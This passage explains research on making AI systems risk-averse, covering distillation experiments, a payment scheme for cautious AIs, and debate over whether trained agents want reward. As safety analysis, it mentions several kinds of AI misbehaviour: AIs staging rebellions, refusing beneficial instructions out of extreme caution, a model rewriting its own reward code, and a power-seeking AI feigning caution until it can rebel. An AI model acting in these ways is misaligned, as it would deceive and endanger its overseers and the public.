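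Dhoot and colleagues tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", that described CARA preferences with a = 0.01. A copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions acted as the teacher. The student, which did not see the constitution, wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations, such as decisions about personal finances or charitable grants, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for those answers. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' questions, none of the situations was a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

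The researchers used two Gemma and two Qwen models. On the original questions, the Gemma students nearly matched their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. But when the researchers altered the format, for example by replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely" or asking the model to act through a software tool, the best students from the two Qwen models made the cautious choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on Zhang and colleagues' questions. The directly trained Gemma models did as well as the best Gemma students or better. Reporting the best of twelve students probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

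Some models learned the wrong degree of caution. The directly trained models often put a whole budget into the gamble when they could divide it freely. The student based on the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the break-even point. Dhoot and colleagues also found an unintended increase in all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

### Would a cautious AI be useful?

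In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter objected that an AI with an important role in a large company, or one trying to solve a hard safety problem, has to take risks. Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be cautious only about its own resources. They compare the AI to a hedge fund trader, who may be careful with personal savings but receives a bonus that encourages bolder trades with the fund's money. The PARL payment rule would achieve this exactly if the user's profit replaced the reward, because the AI would then maximise the user's expected profit while remaining risk-averse about its own pay.

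A risk-averse AI need not stop working hard once it has earned a few hundred dollars, even though more money adds so little utility. Its utilities only describe its choices between gambles, so if it does not mind effort, it will work as hard to get from 1,000 to 1,001 dollars as from 10 to 11. People often work less when they are rich because they also value rest, but Thornley and MacAskill think developers can probably avoid training an AI to value rest.

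Work that nobody can assess yet is a harder case. The commenter argued that if money is the AI's only motive, developers will get work only as good as they can measure. Thornley and MacAskill suggest promising payment for later, when people can judge the work. To be worth 393 dollars today, a payment made in five years would have to be about 633 dollars at a discount rate of 10 per cent. That sum is small, but the AI must still believe that the developers will exist, remember the promise and recognise good work.

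Another commenter suggested that risk-neutral or even risk-seeking AIs might be preferable, because they would attempt hopeless rebellions and give people convincing evidence of the danger. The reply was that an AI would not try without some chance of success, and that cautious AIs could provide evidence by accepting money to reveal their goals. The commenter still thought a failed rebellion would persuade more people, but said that on balance they would probably prefer AIs to be risk-averse.

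CARA utility could also make an AI refuse useful instructions, because the disutility of a loss grows exponentially with its size. Suppose an AI cares about a score s that can be negative, with a utility of 1 − exp(−0.01s). It must choose between a certain score of 0 and a gamble with a one in 100 million chance of −2,000 and otherwise an enormous positive score. The bad outcome has a utility of about −485 million, which lowers the gamble's expected utility by nearly 5, while the good outcome can raise it by at most 1, so the AI refuses the gamble. If the score measured human welfare, the AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good. Thornley and MacAskill add that it might try to wipe out humanity to rule out a worse fate.

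Payment helps here if the AI can spend it on its goals even after a catastrophe. At one point per dollar, a payment of 394 dollars raises the score from −2,000 to −1,606, which removes 98 per cent of the lost utility. A catastrophe therefore matters to the AI mainly if it is not paid. If it expects to be paid in 90 per cent of catastrophes, it will follow instructions that multiply the overall risk by up to about 10.

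This is not enough if the initial risk is very small, because an instruction might then multiply that risk by 1,000, and the AI would need to be over 99.9 per cent sure of its pay in a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill concede that the problem is not fully solved, and advise against giving a CARA agent the sole goal of maximising welfare. They prefer to combine CARA with the goal of following instructions within fixed rules. Serious disobedience then counts as the catastrophe, so the AI's caution should favour obedience.

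### Does a trained AI want reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained agent wants reward. In common learning algorithms, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that took it to the bin. Those computations may represent rubbish, bins or a tidy room, and the robot can do the job perfectly without representing reward at all. Turner did not rule out agents that want reward, and an agent that plans by explicitly calculating future reward does pursue it.

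Later researchers have treated reward-seeking as a real possibility for language models. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming lists it among several possible results of training. In 2024 Carson Denison and others reported that a model trained on tasks with exploitable scoring rewrote the code that calculated its own reward in rare cases. The model may have learned to exploit scoring rules without pursuing reward for its own sake.

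An AI's attitude to risk can't be inferred from its reward function. Suppose an AI is trained to maximise the expected number of dollars it earns for users. When training includes gambles, it favours the option with the higher average payoff. The resulting AI might want reward, want dollars or just want to finish its tasks. These motives can produce the same behaviour in training but different choices when the AI is offered either 40 dollars for itself or a 50% chance of 100 dollars.

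Thornley and MacAskill prefer real resources to points that developers could hand out for free, partly because an AI might learn to be cautious about points but remain risk-neutral about something else it cares about, such as paperclips. It would then still have a reason to rebel. They conjecture that training with real resources would change the AI's deeper goals. Suppose the AI knows that each dollar buys one paperclip. To be cautious about dollars, it must either become risk-averse about paperclips too, or hold false beliefs or choose irrationally, which would lower its performance on other tasks.

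The conjecture is plausible for an AI whose goals and choices are consistent with each other. But training might only teach the AI to choose cautiously when asked about money and probabilities, without changing its other goals. An AI that already wanted power could also pretend to be cautious until it had a good chance to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion seems quick to teach, so developers might instil it before an AI knows enough to deceive them. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. But with so few examples, it may have learned only how to answer questions about gambles.
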